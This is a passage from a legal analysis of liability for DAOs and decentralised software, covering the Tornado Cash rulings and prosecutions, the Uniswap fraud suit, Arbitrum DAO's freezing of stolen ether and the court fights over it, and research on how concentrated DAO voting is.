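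The Fifth Circuit expressly took no position on Pitman's holding that Tornado Cash was an entity OFAC could sanction, or on whether such an entity had an interest in the pools. OFAC can therefore still argue that a DAO is an organisation and try to block property it does own, such as its treasury. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their software, and that the court's reasoning would probably not help them. Uniswap's token holders, for example, can switch on a fee in contracts that are otherwise fixed. Orrick had allowed the CFTC to sue Ooki DAO because its voters controlled the keys, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to.

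### Lifting the sanctions

The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 (OFAC, 2025). The Treasury presented this as its own choice and cited "novel legal and policy issues" (quoted in WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025).

On the same day, OFAC told the court in Texas that the case was moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide. CoinDesk (2025) suggested that OFAC may have wanted to avoid an order making the removal permanent. In late April, Pitman nevertheless declared the sanctions unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing them.

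Semenov stayed on the list as an individual. OFAC dropped one ground for listing him, related to cyberattacks, but kept another, related to North Korea. The argument about ownerless code could not help him because he is a person.

### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev, who is Russian and lived near Amsterdam, two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, the term the prosecutor had requested. The judges also refused to return a Porsche and cryptocurrency worth about €1.9 million.

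According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, De Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the judges held that Tornado Cash itself concealed stolen ether, which is money laundering. They held Pertsev and his co-founders responsible for what the software did because it worked exactly as they had designed it. Pertsev argued that he had no technical means of preventing abuse, but the judges replied that he could have built such means in and had chosen not to.

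The judges also found that he knew about the laundering. He belonged to chat groups that discussed thefts of ether and the arrival of the proceeds in Tornado Cash, and he kept developing the software until his arrest. When victims or investigators contacted him, he told them he could do nothing. The judges linked 36 thefts to $1.2 billion of laundered ether using a cautious method, and a broader method gave $2.2 billion.

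Tornado Cash's move to a DAO made no difference to Pertsev's liability. According to Peters & Peters' *If Craig Davide made court cases* (2024), the founders had kept 30% of the DAO's voting rights, and the judges refused to see Pertsev as a "powerless third party". Heise's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes the judges' finding that the unchangeable contracts were "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers".

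The Fifth Circuit's history of the project strengthens that finding. The Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten, in *Tornado Cash the developer as co-perpetrator of money laundering*, reports that the Dutch judges considered the basic operations unchangeable from the start. If Willett is right that the founders could still update the pools until 2020, they had a means of control and gave it up about a year after the launch.

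Pertsev appealed, and the court released him from detention in early 2025 so that he could work on his case. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, the appeal court had not set a hearing date by mid-2026, and the moderator of a panel at Dutch Blockchain Week hoped the hearing would take place in 2027. There is no sign that this had changed by early December 2026.

### Storm's trial in New York

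US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Semenov has not stood trial. Storm's four-week jury trial before Judge Katherine Polk Failla began in July 2025. On 6 August the jury returned a verdict on only one of the three charges.

| Charge | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to run a money transmitting business that moved criminal proceeds | Guilty | Storm has asked the judge to overturn it |
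| Conspiracy to launder money | None, because the jurors could not agree | Retrial due on 26 April 2027 |
| Conspiracy to break sanctions on North Korea | None, because the jurors could not agree | Retrial due on 26 April 2027 |

The first charge originally accused Storm of failing to register the business and of helping to move money he knew to be criminal. Prosecutors dropped the registration accusation after the Justice Department changed its policy on digital currencies in April 2025, but kept the other. *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the sum as more than $1 billion. Storm's lawyers objected that an ordinary transmitter takes a customer's money and pays it out, while he never held anyone's ether and could not have stopped a withdrawal.

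Prosecutors therefore concentrated on what the founders still ran. In the indictment, they alleged that the founders paid for the website and other infrastructure, promoted the service, and made millions of dollars from it. They also alleged that the founders designed the relayer system partly to raise the value of TORN, which the founders held in large amounts. After the Lazarus Group moved $455 million through the service, the founders announced a filter to stop addresses on the sanctions list from using the website, but allegedly agreed in private messages that it would not work. A thief could get around it by first moving the ether to a new address, or by using the pools directly.

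The filter is evidence for both sides. It shows that the founders could change how most people reached Tornado Cash years after they had lost control of the pools, so they were still operating part of the service. It also supports Storm's claim that no change to the website could have kept a determined hacker out. If prosecutors described the private messages accurately, the founders told the public they were complying with sanctions while believing they were not.

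Storm asked Failla to throw out all three charges, arguing that prosecutors had not proved criminal intent and should never have brought the case in New York, according to DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial*. Eisenberg's commodities convictions over Mango were thrown out because of a similar argument about location, but the argument failed for Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court found enough connection with Washington, D.C., and upheld the verdict in September 2026. Sterlingov's appeal also concerned whether the forensic evidence linked him to the service, whereas nobody disputes that Storm built Tornado Cash. Storm's case is about whether building and promoting it amounted to running a business.

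Failla heard the motion in April 2026. One prosecutor caused a stir by implying that anyone whose money had mixed with criminal money in the pools might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. That theory would cover Almeida and Vitale, but a court seems unlikely to accept it without proof of what each user knew. Amanda Tuminelli, who heads the DeFi Education Fund, accused the government of misrepresenting how this kind of website works.

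On 25 August Failla moved Roman Storm's retrial to April 2027 because she had still not ruled, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). No ruling had come to light by early December. Two of the three charges remain open because the jury could not agree on a verdict.

### Fraudulent tokens on Uniswap

While the Storm case was pending, Failla also had to decide whether the makers of Uniswap were liable for scams that others ran on it.

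Anyone can create a token and offer it on Uniswap by opening a pool that trades it for ether. Suppose a swindler creates a million tokens and puts them in a pool with 10 ether. Uniswap's basic formula sets the price so that the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of ether stays the same, here 10 million. Buyers then send in 90 ether and receive 900,000 tokens, which leaves 100 ether and 100,000 tokens in the pool. The swindler, who put in 10 ether, withdraws all 100 along with the remaining tokens. The buyers still own their tokens but have nobody to sell them to.

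Nessa Risley and other traders lost money on several dozen tokens that they described as scams. They could not identify the issuers, so in 2022 they sued Universal Navigation, which does business as Uniswap Labs, along with its founder Hayden Adams and three venture capital firms, including Paradigm and a16z (*Risley v. Universal Navigation*).

The traders relied mainly on two rules of federal securities law. One lets a party cancel a contract that breaks the law, and the other is the statutory seller rule that was central to the Lido case. Failla dismissed the lawsuit in August 2023, comparing it to suing the maker of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to rob a bank.

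The Second Circuit upheld Failla's decision on the federal claims on 26 February 2025, in an order that does not set a precedent. On the contract claim, the judges distinguished Uniswap's general code from the sale of a particular token. The code also handles lawful trades, such as exchanging ether for a token that tracks Bitcoin, so any unlawful contract was the one with the token's unknown issuer. On the seller claim, they agreed with Failla that writing the program used to trade the scam tokens did not make the defendants sellers, because they had neither owned and transferred the tokens nor solicited anyone to buy them.

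Failla had declined to hear the state-law claims, which included helping others to commit fraud, once the federal claims were dismissed. The Second Circuit sent them back because she had not considered whether a separate statute on large class actions gave her authority over them. She dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, DL News reported. Under New York law, a person who helps with a fraud is liable only if they actually knew about it and gave substantial assistance. Uniswap's makers knew that some tokens on the exchange were scams, but that does not show that they knew a particular token was one before somebody bought it.

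The traders had some evidence of control. Uniswap Labs ran the main website and had removed about a hundred tokens from it in July 2021. It could therefore have made many scams harder to find, although anybody could still have traded the same tokens through the contracts. But Uniswap Labs had less to gain from each trade than the traders' case implied, because the whole trading fee then went to whoever had supplied the pool with tokens, who in a scam was often the swindler.

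DL News suggested that the Uniswap decision made Failla look sympathetic to some of Storm's arguments. This is plausible only up to a point. The traders had to show that Uniswap's makers were sellers or knew of particular frauds, whereas the jury that convicted Storm heard evidence about what he learned of specific thefts and what he did next.

### Whether publishing code should make anyone answerable

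Judith de Boer, Pertsev's lawyer, argues that the Dutch judges treated a neutral tool as criminal and punished its author. In the DeFi Education Fund's report of the panel, she compares this to raiding a car manufacturer because somebody used one of its cars for a getaway. She also asks whether developers who cannot change their code should be held responsible forever for what strangers do with it.

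The comparison with cars is weaker than it sounds, because the judges thought Tornado Cash was suited to criminals, rather than being a general-purpose product that criminals happened to use. In their view, it combined the best available concealment with almost nothing that would let anyone identify or investigate a user. That finding is open to dispute, because if $7 billion passed through the pools and $2.2 billion of it was criminal, more than two-thirds had no proven connection with crime. People would not normally call a locksmith a burglars' supplier if two-thirds of his customers were honest, though they might well if he kept hearing about burglaries by the other third.

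De Boer's question about eternity is much harder to answer. Once the founders had made the pools unchangeable, they could not stop a withdrawal, even under threat of punishment. Any liability has to rest on choices they could make, such as releasing the pools in that form, keeping the website open or promoting the service. The Dutch conviction covers July 2019 to August 2022, when Pertsev was still working on the software, so the judges did not have to decide about a developer who publishes a program and then stops working on it. But their reasoning would also apply to that developer, because it relies so heavily on the original design.

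The opposing argument, made by the blog Moneyness (2024), is that acquitting Pertsev would have been dangerous because it would have shown everyone how to avoid responsibility. A bank that laundered money for North Korea could not excuse itself by showing that it had programmed its computers to accept every deposit and then destroyed the password. The founders of Tornado Cash foresaw that thieves would use it, or at least soon learned that they did, and people who had lost hundreds of millions of dollars found that nobody could help them. bZx's founders had also hoped that giving up control would put the business beyond the reach of regulators, but its token holders could still change the software.

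This argument is strong against people who run a service around fixed code, earn money from it and know who its customers are, but much weaker against people who only publish code. The same rule would threaten people who write encryption software, which hides criminals' messages along with everyone else's. André Omietanski, the general counsel of the software company Aztec Labs, warned the Dutch panel that uncertainty about liability would drive developers out of Europe.

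The US Justice Department has moved towards this distinction. In August 2025, two weeks after Storm's verdict, a senior official announced that merely writing code without bad intent is not a crime. He added that prosecutors would not bring new charges of the kind Storm was convicted of where software is truly decentralised and nobody else has custody or control of users' assets. Prosecutors still asked to retry Storm on the other two charges, and a later administration could reverse the policy.

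A rule that excuses anyone who has given up control would also encourage developers to throw away keys that could protect customers. Keys can be stolen, as bZx's were, but Mango's council could not have closed its platform without that kind of control. The choice between protecting privacy and keeping out stolen money may be less stark than it was in 2020. In 2023 Buterin and four co-authors described a design called Privacy Pools, which lets a user prove that a withdrawal did not come from a list of known thefts without revealing which deposit it came from. A working version opened on Ethereum in 2025. That makes it harder for developers to claim that privacy requires accepting stolen money, but it is little evidence of what Pertsev could have built in 2019.

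## Arbitrum DAO, 2026: courts give orders to an organisation that holds stolen funds

Nobody could stop a thief from withdrawing ether from Tornado Cash's pools, but on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, nine people acting together can move anyone's ether without the owner's key. In April 2026 they moved about $71 million of ether that hackers had taken in an attack on another service, Kelp DAO. They left it under the control of Arbitrum DAO, whose members govern the network by voting with a token called ARB.

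Days later, families with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea served the DAO with a notice forbidding it to release the ether, which they said belonged to North Korea. In May a New York judge let the DAO pass the ether to a company but did not decide who owned it. No later ruling on ownership had come to light by early December 2026, when the DAO was voting on a second batch of stolen assets, taken from the exchange Binance.

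### A false message and real loans

Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. Customers can borrow against rsETH and move it between blockchains through a bridge. A bridge typically locks tokens on one blockchain and issues matching ones on another, so it is safe only if the messages between the two are genuine. Kelp's bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero, in which separate verifiers confirm each message. According to the law firm Travers Smith's briefing *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), the rsETH bridge required confirmation from only one verifier.

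On 18 April 2026 attackers obtained that confirmation for a false message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. They deposited the tokens as collateral with Aave and other lending services and borrowed about $236 million of ether. They had no reason to repay it, and the rsETH they left behind no longer had enough ether backing it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) put Aave's bad debt at about $190 million, while yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* put it at up to $230 million.

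Travers Smith blamed the arrangements around the code more than the code itself, because a system with a single verifier fails when that verifier does. LayerZero blamed the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hacking team that had also used Tornado Cash. Eureka, which votes in Arbitrum DAO, suggested that Aave might have caught the weakness if it had employed more people to check tokens before accepting them.

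A negligence claim would depend largely on who had chosen to rely on one verifier. No lawsuit over the flaw had come to light by early December, perhaps because customers who get their money back have little to sue for. Aave, Kelp, LayerZero and others formed a relief fund called DeFi United, which had pledges of more than $311 million by early May, according to Unchained.

### Nine signatures instead of a key

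About 30,766 ether of the stolen funds had reached an address on Arbitrum that only the attackers' key should have been able to empty. On 21 April, Arbitrum's Security Council moved the ether out without that key, using a method described in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

Arbitrum handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum but relies on smart contracts that run on Ethereum. One of these, the Inbox, passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that could also send a message that appeared to come from any address. It then sent one that appeared to come from the attackers and moved their ether to a new address ending in 0DA0, and restored the original Inbox. All of this happened in one Ethereum transaction, so if any step had failed, none would have taken effect. Only a DAO vote can move the ether from the new address.

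The council has twelve members, and nine must sign. ARB holders elect six members every six months, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026). The members at the time included Taylor Monahan, a security specialist, and Griff Green, who had helped rescue ether from The DAO in 2016. Green wrote that the council had acted after "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Arbitrum said in a statement quoted by NewsBTC that law enforcement had provided information about the attacker's identity.

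The 2016 reversal worked only because most of Ethereum's users chose to install new software. On Arbitrum, nine elected council members achieved much the same result without users having to do anything. This makes it very hard to claim that nobody is in charge of Arbitrum, at least in an emergency. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about Tornado Cash's ownerless pools would do little to support that claim, because Arbitrum's council can override any user.

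Travers Smith expects courts to notice this kind of power. In 2023 the English High Court ordered Oazo Apps, the company behind the Oasis application, to use a weakness in its own software to recover assets stolen in the $320 million Wormhole bridge theft. A judge could similarly order the people who govern a network to return stolen assets.

The council's power may also bring duties. In *Tulip Trading*, a company asked the English courts to rule that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to help owners whose coins were stolen or inaccessible. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held only that the question deserved a trial. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, thinks the answer depends on how much control the developers have. Arbitrum's council has much more control than Bitcoin's developers, so someone whose loss it declined to reverse would have a better case than the company did. An innocent person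 whose assets it moved by mistake might also have a claim.

The council had no published rules for deciding between such cases. Several people on Arbitrum's forum praised the freeze but asked for rules. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that nothing obvious prevented the council from adding the function again for another purpose.

### The notice posted on the forum

None of this made the council responsible for Kelp's losses, since it ran neither Kelp nor Aave. But Arbitrum DAO now held ether that other people wanted. On 1 May the lawyer Charles Gerstein, whose firm had sued bZx DAO and Lido DAO, posted a restraining notice on Arbitrum's forum, in the thread where Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero and colleagues' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) proposed giving the ether to the relief fund. His clients had no connection with Kelp but held three US judgments against North Korea. MEXC, a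 cryptocurrency exchange, republished a summary of the attacks behind those judgments.

| Judgment | Attack | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calderon-Cardona*, 2010 | Massacre at Lod Airport, Israel | $78 million | $300 million |
| *Kim*, 2015 | Killing of the Reverend Kim Dong-shik | $30 million | $300 million |
| *Kaplan*, 2016 | Hezbollah's attacks in the 2006 Lebanon war, which North Korea allegedly supported | $38 million | $131 million |
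| Total, before interest | | $146 million | $731 million |

The total is about $877 million, and the compensation alone is twice the value of the ether.

The creditors' lawyers signed the notice, which news reports called a court order. The court had authorised them to serve it but had not found that the ether belonged to North Korea. Under New York's statute, anyone who holds a debtor's property and receives such a notice may not transfer the property for up to a year, and a breach is punishable as contempt of court. For the notice to take effect, the creditor need only state that the debtor has an interest in a specified asset, and Gerstein specified the balance at the 0DA0 address. If the asset belongs to somebody else, the creditor is liable to the owner for any damage the restraint causes.

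The creditors served Arbitrum DAO through its forum, as the CFTC had done with Ooki DAO. They also mailed copies to the legal entities behind the DAO, the council's members and large holders of ARB, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds*. ForkLog reported that the court papers described the DAO as a general partnership. Gerstein's firm had used that theory in earlier cases to pursue investors with money. Here it helped identify people whom a judge could punish if the ether moved.

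Unchained pointed out that the council's freeze had brought the ether within reach of American courts. While the ether was at the attackers' address, the creditors had nobody to serve with court papers.

### Whose ether it was

On 4 May Aave LLC, an American company that helps develop Aave's software, asked Judge Margaret Garnett to cancel the notice, according to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. Its law firm, Morrison Cohen, had defended the bZx founder Kyle Kistner. Aave argued that the creditors were only guessing that Lazarus had carried out the theft, and that holding stolen assets briefly does not make a thief their owner. It also demanded that the creditors put up a $300 million cash bond.

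The creditors relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which let victims of terrorism collect from the assets of states that sponsor it. They argued that the ether belonged to North Korea because Lazarus works for North Korea and had held it. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that holding the ether meant owning it. A forum user replied to Gerstein that a thief gets no title to stolen property. If creditors could ignore this rule, a burglar's creditors could collect his debts from his victims.

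But the creditors may have a better argument than the forum user recognised. The user assumed that the ether belonged to holders of rsETH. The attackers stole rsETH, however, and probably got the ether by borrowing against it. Under American law, someone who tricks an owner into handing over property, unlike someone who simply takes it, gets a kind of title, which the owner can cancel. The creditors could therefore argue that North Korea acquired an interest in the ether, because Aave's lenders handed it over through loans that the software approved. The victims still seem to have the stronger case, because a cheated owner who can trace the property normally comes before the cheat's ordinary creditors.

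Because of the loans, two groups of victims, rsETH holders and Aave's lenders, might claim the same ether. DeFi United avoided this conflict by using one fund to restore rsETH's backing and return the lending markets to normal.

Critics also objected to the creditors' conduct. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT called the strategy "predatory". Monahan said that Gerstein's firm had earlier claimed digital dollars frozen after a 2023 theft from the exchange HTX, although the US government had already gone to court over them and expected to return them to the victims. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit From Arbitrum* reported the accusation. But the families had waited between nine and sixteen years for payment from a government that ignores American courts. One forum user also thought that DeFi United had already raised enough to cover the losses. If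 so, the fund's backers might bear much of the cost of losing the ether, and Kelp's customers less. Who bears the loss may affect how harsh the creditors' claim seems, but not who owns the ether.

### The order of 8 May

A non-binding poll on the release ran from 30 April to 7 May. It drew 182 million votes in favour, about 91% of the total, and nearly all the rest were abstentions. The poll could not move the ether, so it did not breach the notice.

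Garnett heard the lawyers on 6 May and issued an order two days later. She allowed the DAO to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC and to carry out the transfer. The restraint would still apply after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not spend the ether or give it to anyone until the court agreed or the notice lapsed. Garnett reserved her decision on everything else, including the bond and the creditors' right to the money.

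The arrangement suited almost everyone, because the judge would deal with an American company that had promised to obey the court, and the DAO would no longer hold the disputed ether. Aave and its partners had first planned to use a wallet that needed signatures from any three of Aave, Kelp, EtherFi and the security company Certora. On 11 May they amended the proposal to name Aave LLC alone. One forum user suggested paying the ether straight into Kelp's bridge instead, because Aave LLC would be "a much easier entity to control and sue". That would have ignored the notice and exposed anyone who took part to punishment.

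L2BEAT's governance team voted for the amended plan and argued that the court had not compelled the DAO to do anything, according to *[Constitutional] AIP*. The team was right, because Garnett had only given permission, but members could only approve the plan or leave the ether where it was. Another delegate noticed that the code would send 0.05 ether less than the text promised and worried about how that would look in court. A developer explained that the difference, about a hundred dollars, would pay the transaction fee.

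The large majority in the poll suggests that the binding vote passed, but its final count and the date of any transfer are unclear.

### What the delegates risked

Before the order, Bankless had warned that moving the ether could make council members, voters and even ordinary ARB holders personally liable. In the Ooki DAO case, voting had mattered as a sign of membership. In Arbitrum DAO, a binding vote can release assets through code, without an official making the payment, so voting for the release might itself be the forbidden act. A delegate who had read Gerstein's post could hardly claim to be unaware of the notice. If the DAO was a partnership, the other members might also have to share any penalty.

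The legal danger to delegates is hard to judge. A delegate with a small share of the votes can hardly be said to transfer $71 million, and a judge might hesitate to punish thousands of strangers for supporting a refund to victims of theft. But a publicly named delegate who had millions of votes and had received the notice would be an obvious target. At least one delegate abstained from the poll because of the legal risk, and others said their final vote would depend on better protection.

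They had noticed that in the original proposal Aave Labs offered an indemnity, a promise to cover legal losses, to the Arbitrum Foundation, the software company Offchain Labs and the Security Council, but not to the delegates. The DAO had an insurance scheme, and one delegate asked what would happen if the insurer refused a claim or the money ran out. Even a full indemnity could only have reimbursed a delegate, because a private promise cannot stop a judge from enforcing an order. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* made a similar point.

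Garnett's order removed the main risk by stating that anyone who started the transaction, voted on it or took part in the transfer "shall not be in violation of the Restraining Notice". It did not protect them against claims by other people, such as a Kelp customer who objected to the transfer, or decide whether the DAO was a partnership or who its partners were.

### The second freeze

On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. American authorities blamed North Korea, according to Varghese's *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*. Within a day, Arbitrum's council used the same method as in April to seize 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB from an address connected with the theft.

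The ARB tokens carried votes. Anyone with 1 million delegated ARB can submit a binding proposal, and the most important proposals need at least 150 million votes. By delegating the stolen tokens, the thief could have proposed changes to Arbitrum and supplied nearly half of the minimum votes needed.

Binance repaid its customers from its own money and then asked the DAO on 5 November to hand over the frozen assets. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) describes the terms. Three Binance companies would indemnify the Arbitrum Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council's members without limit, but the indemnity again left out the delegates. The agreements would fall under New York law, and the companies would have to sign them before the binding vote. Binance had taken account of the earlier fight and promised to pause if a court order restricted the transfer.

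On 18 November Binance obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order against the unidentified thieves from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre. Binance can serve the order on the blockchain and updates a list of about 26,000 suspect addresses, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reported that the court also ordered 18 firms, including Circle, which issues a digital dollar, to keep stolen tokens frozen. The court set a further hearing for 1 December.

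It is unclear whether any of those orders covers the assets Arbitrum DAO holds, or what happened at the hearing. A conflict like the one in New York seems unlikely, because Binance asked for the freeze and would also receive the assets, so it could ask the judge to permit the transfer. Binance's claim is also simpler than that of Kelp's victims, because Binance says it can trace the assets to its own wallets.

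Gerstein's notice may be a bigger obstacle. It covered both the ether from Kelp and any property in which North Korea had an interest that later came into the DAO's possession. Such a notice can last a year, so it could still bind the DAO, unless the restraint now applies only to Aave LLC. Garnett's protection for voters covered only the transfer to Aave LLC. The creditors would also have better evidence of who the thieves were than in April, when they relied on LayerZero. They would still have to show that North Korea owned what it had stolen, and there is no sign that they have claimed the Binance assets.

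The DAO went ahead with its vote. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that by 2 December holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the minimum of 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and the DAO's rules then impose a delay of at least 18 days. Even if the proposal passed, no funds could move before about 22 December, which would leave the creditors time to object.

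## The tests for responsibility applied to one organisation, with and without a legal wrapper

Courts, regulators and plaintiffs have tried five tests for who might be held responsible for a DAO: whether a person manages it, votes in it, holds its tokens, takes part in running its business or can move its money. The number of people each test covers depends on how DAOs divide power in practice, which several research teams have measured.

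### How few people decide

Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, started with all 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a website that DAOs use for voting. They removed test projects, duplicates and tokens they could not match to a market price, which left 54. In many DAOs a token carries a vote only after its owner registers it by assigning the vote to a wallet, either their own or someone else's. On 5 October 2026, in the 52 DAOs with usable figures, the largest delegate controlled a median of 42% of registered votes, and the ten largest controlled 98%.

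Few tokens are used to vote on any one decision. Median turnout was 4.3% of all tokens, and the mean was 9.4% because a few DAOs had much higher turnout. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where this could be calculated, the largest delegate alone could meet the quorum, though others could still vote against and defeat the proposal. In 11 DAOs the quorum was larger than the total registered votes, so nothing could pass until more holders registered.

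More than half of the 54 DAOs had not finished a vote in the previous year, but the active ones were just as concentrated. Counting wallets can overstate the number of people, because one person may control several.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Tokens must be registered for voting in 36 of the DAOs, where on average only 21% of the tokens outside treasuries and lock-ups were registered. Exchanges held many of the unregistered tokens, and on average they held more than 10% of all tokens outside treasuries and lock-ups.

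Founders and other insiders rarely hold a majority of the votes. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of 872 DAOs found that insiders had, on average, enough votes to decide alone in about 66 of them (7.54%).

A plaintiff also needs the names of the people to sue. Born, Gati and colleagues used data from 2022 and 2023 to try to identify the 68 top voters in Aave, MakerDAO, Ampleforth and Uniswap for *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper. They searched forums, social media and code repositories, and used a commercial service for tracing transactions. Between a third and a half of the top voters remained unidentified. The identified voters included individuals, cryptocurrency companies, venture capital firms and student societies.

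### Harbour DAO

Suppose that a lending service called Harbour is governed by a DAO with 100 million tokens. The treasury keeps 10 million and holders own 90 million, of which 19 million, or 21%, have registered to vote. A typical proposal draws 9.4 million votes, and the quorum is 4 million. Five participants matter here:

- The founder maintains the software for a salary and keeps its administrator key, but has sold every token.
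- A venture capital fund owns 8 million tokens, 8% of the total, and has written half of the DAO's proposals.
- A student who owns no tokens votes as a delegate with 1 million that other people have lent.
- One holder bought 500 tokens and voted once, on a new logo.
- Another holder bought 500 tokens and has never voted.

The fund's 8% of the tokens gives it 42% of the registered votes. It can meet the quorum alone, and it casts 8 million of the 9.4 million votes on a typical proposal. To outvote it, opponents would need nearly three-quarters of the other 11 million registered votes.

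A thief copies the administrator key from the founder's laptop and takes $20 million of customers' deposits. The treasury has $6 million it can spend, which leaves customers $14 million short.

| Test, and where it comes from | Founder | Fund | Delegate | Voted once | Never voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages (The DAO) | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Who votes (Ooki DAO) | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
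| Who holds tokens (bZx DAO) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who takes part in running the business (Lido DAO) | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Who can move the money (Arbitrum DAO) | Yes | Through votes | No | No | No |

The consequences of meeting each test differ. If a court used voting, holding or taking part to decide who was a partner, each partner could owe the whole $14 million. The SEC used management to decide whether token buyers were investors who relied on somebody else. In the Arbitrum case, the power to move the ether made certain people useful targets for a court order, but nobody argued that it made them liable for Kelp's losses.

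### Unfair results and easy escapes

Applied to Harbour, the voting test gives the kind of unfair result Mersinger objected to. The founder, whose laptop the thief stole from, owes nothing as a member, while the person who voted on the logo may owe $14 million. The student is probably in the same position as the voter, despite having no stake in the business.

People can also easily profit from a DAO without voting in it. Curve, an exchange governed by a DAO, gives the most votes and the largest share of its fees to holders who lock up their tokens for four years. Many holders avoid the wait by handing their tokens to a service called Convex, which locks up the tokens and votes with them. In return, the holders get a share of the fees and a substitute token they can sell at any time. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53% of Curve's voting power. The voting test would cover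 Convex but not its customers, who receive most of the income. The fund at Harbour could similarly lend its votes to a friendly delegate, though a court might well treat that as a way of voting.

The holding test closes that loophole but covers people who have done nothing except buy a token. It is also awkward for exchanges. If they keep 10% of the tokens that Harbour's holders own, they have 9 million, more than the fund. Pahari and colleagues explain that it is unsettled who owns tokens kept on an exchange. In the bankruptcies of FTX and Celsius, customers ranked as ordinary creditors, as if they had lent their tokens to the company. But when Binance registered customers' tokens to vote on Uniswap in 2022, public protest made it back down. If an exchange owns the tokens, the test makes it a partner in every DAO whose tokens it stores. If the customers own them, they become partners in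 a business in which they cannot vote without first withdrawing their tokens. Judge Burns's broad rule in the bZx case would be hard to apply to these customers, because he based it on the holders' right to vote.

The test of who takes part in running the business gives a more sensible result, because it covers the fund and leaves out both small holders. It is less reliable for the founder, who does the most work but has sold every token and draws a salary. A partner has to be a co-owner, so the founder can claim to be an employee. A customer's lawyer would reply that the founder never took orders from anyone.

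The line between active and passive holders is also vague. According to a post about the Lido ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, every LDO token carries a vote, and it is unclear how to separate partners from other holders with a say. A judge could use voting records to find out whether a holder was able to meet the quorum alone, or how many proposals would have failed without that holder's votes. This would identify Harbour's fund far more reliably than its press release promising to be "active". It would also treat the student fairly, since a delegate who reads every proposal may look busier than a fund that silently decides the result.

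This works only if somebody can identify the fund. If the 8 million votes came from an anonymous wallet, the customers' lawyers could pursue only whoever used a real name on the forum, and that might well be the student.

Custody of a key is the easiest fact to prove, since anyone can read on the blockchain which keys control a contract. At Harbour, the founder held the key. But custody is a poor reason for making anyone pay, because a careful founder would have held it too. The customers would have a better claim that the founder was negligent in leaving a powerful key on a laptop. Custody still matters to that claim, since it shows that the founder was able to prevent the theft.

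A founder can escape this test by splitting the key among people in several countries, which is also good security. Destroying the key would also work, but then nobody could protect customers.

The tests of management and key custody both point to the founder, and the test of taking part points to the fund. Only these two participants could have prevented the loss. The founder could have stored the key properly, and the fund could have proposed, and almost certainly passed, a vote demanding that the founder hand it over. The small holders could only have objected on the forum.

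### Wyoming's two legal wrappers

A DAO can avoid much of this uncertainty by adopting a legal wrapper, and Wyoming offers two. Under its 2021 law, a DAO is a limited liability company (LLC) that smart contracts may run in whole or in part (Wyoming Legislature, *Decentralized autonomous organizations*, 2021). An LLC's owners, called members, normally risk only what they put in. The law required at least one member and a name that includes "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" (Wyoming Legislature, 2021). The company must also keep a registered agent in the state to receive lawsuits.

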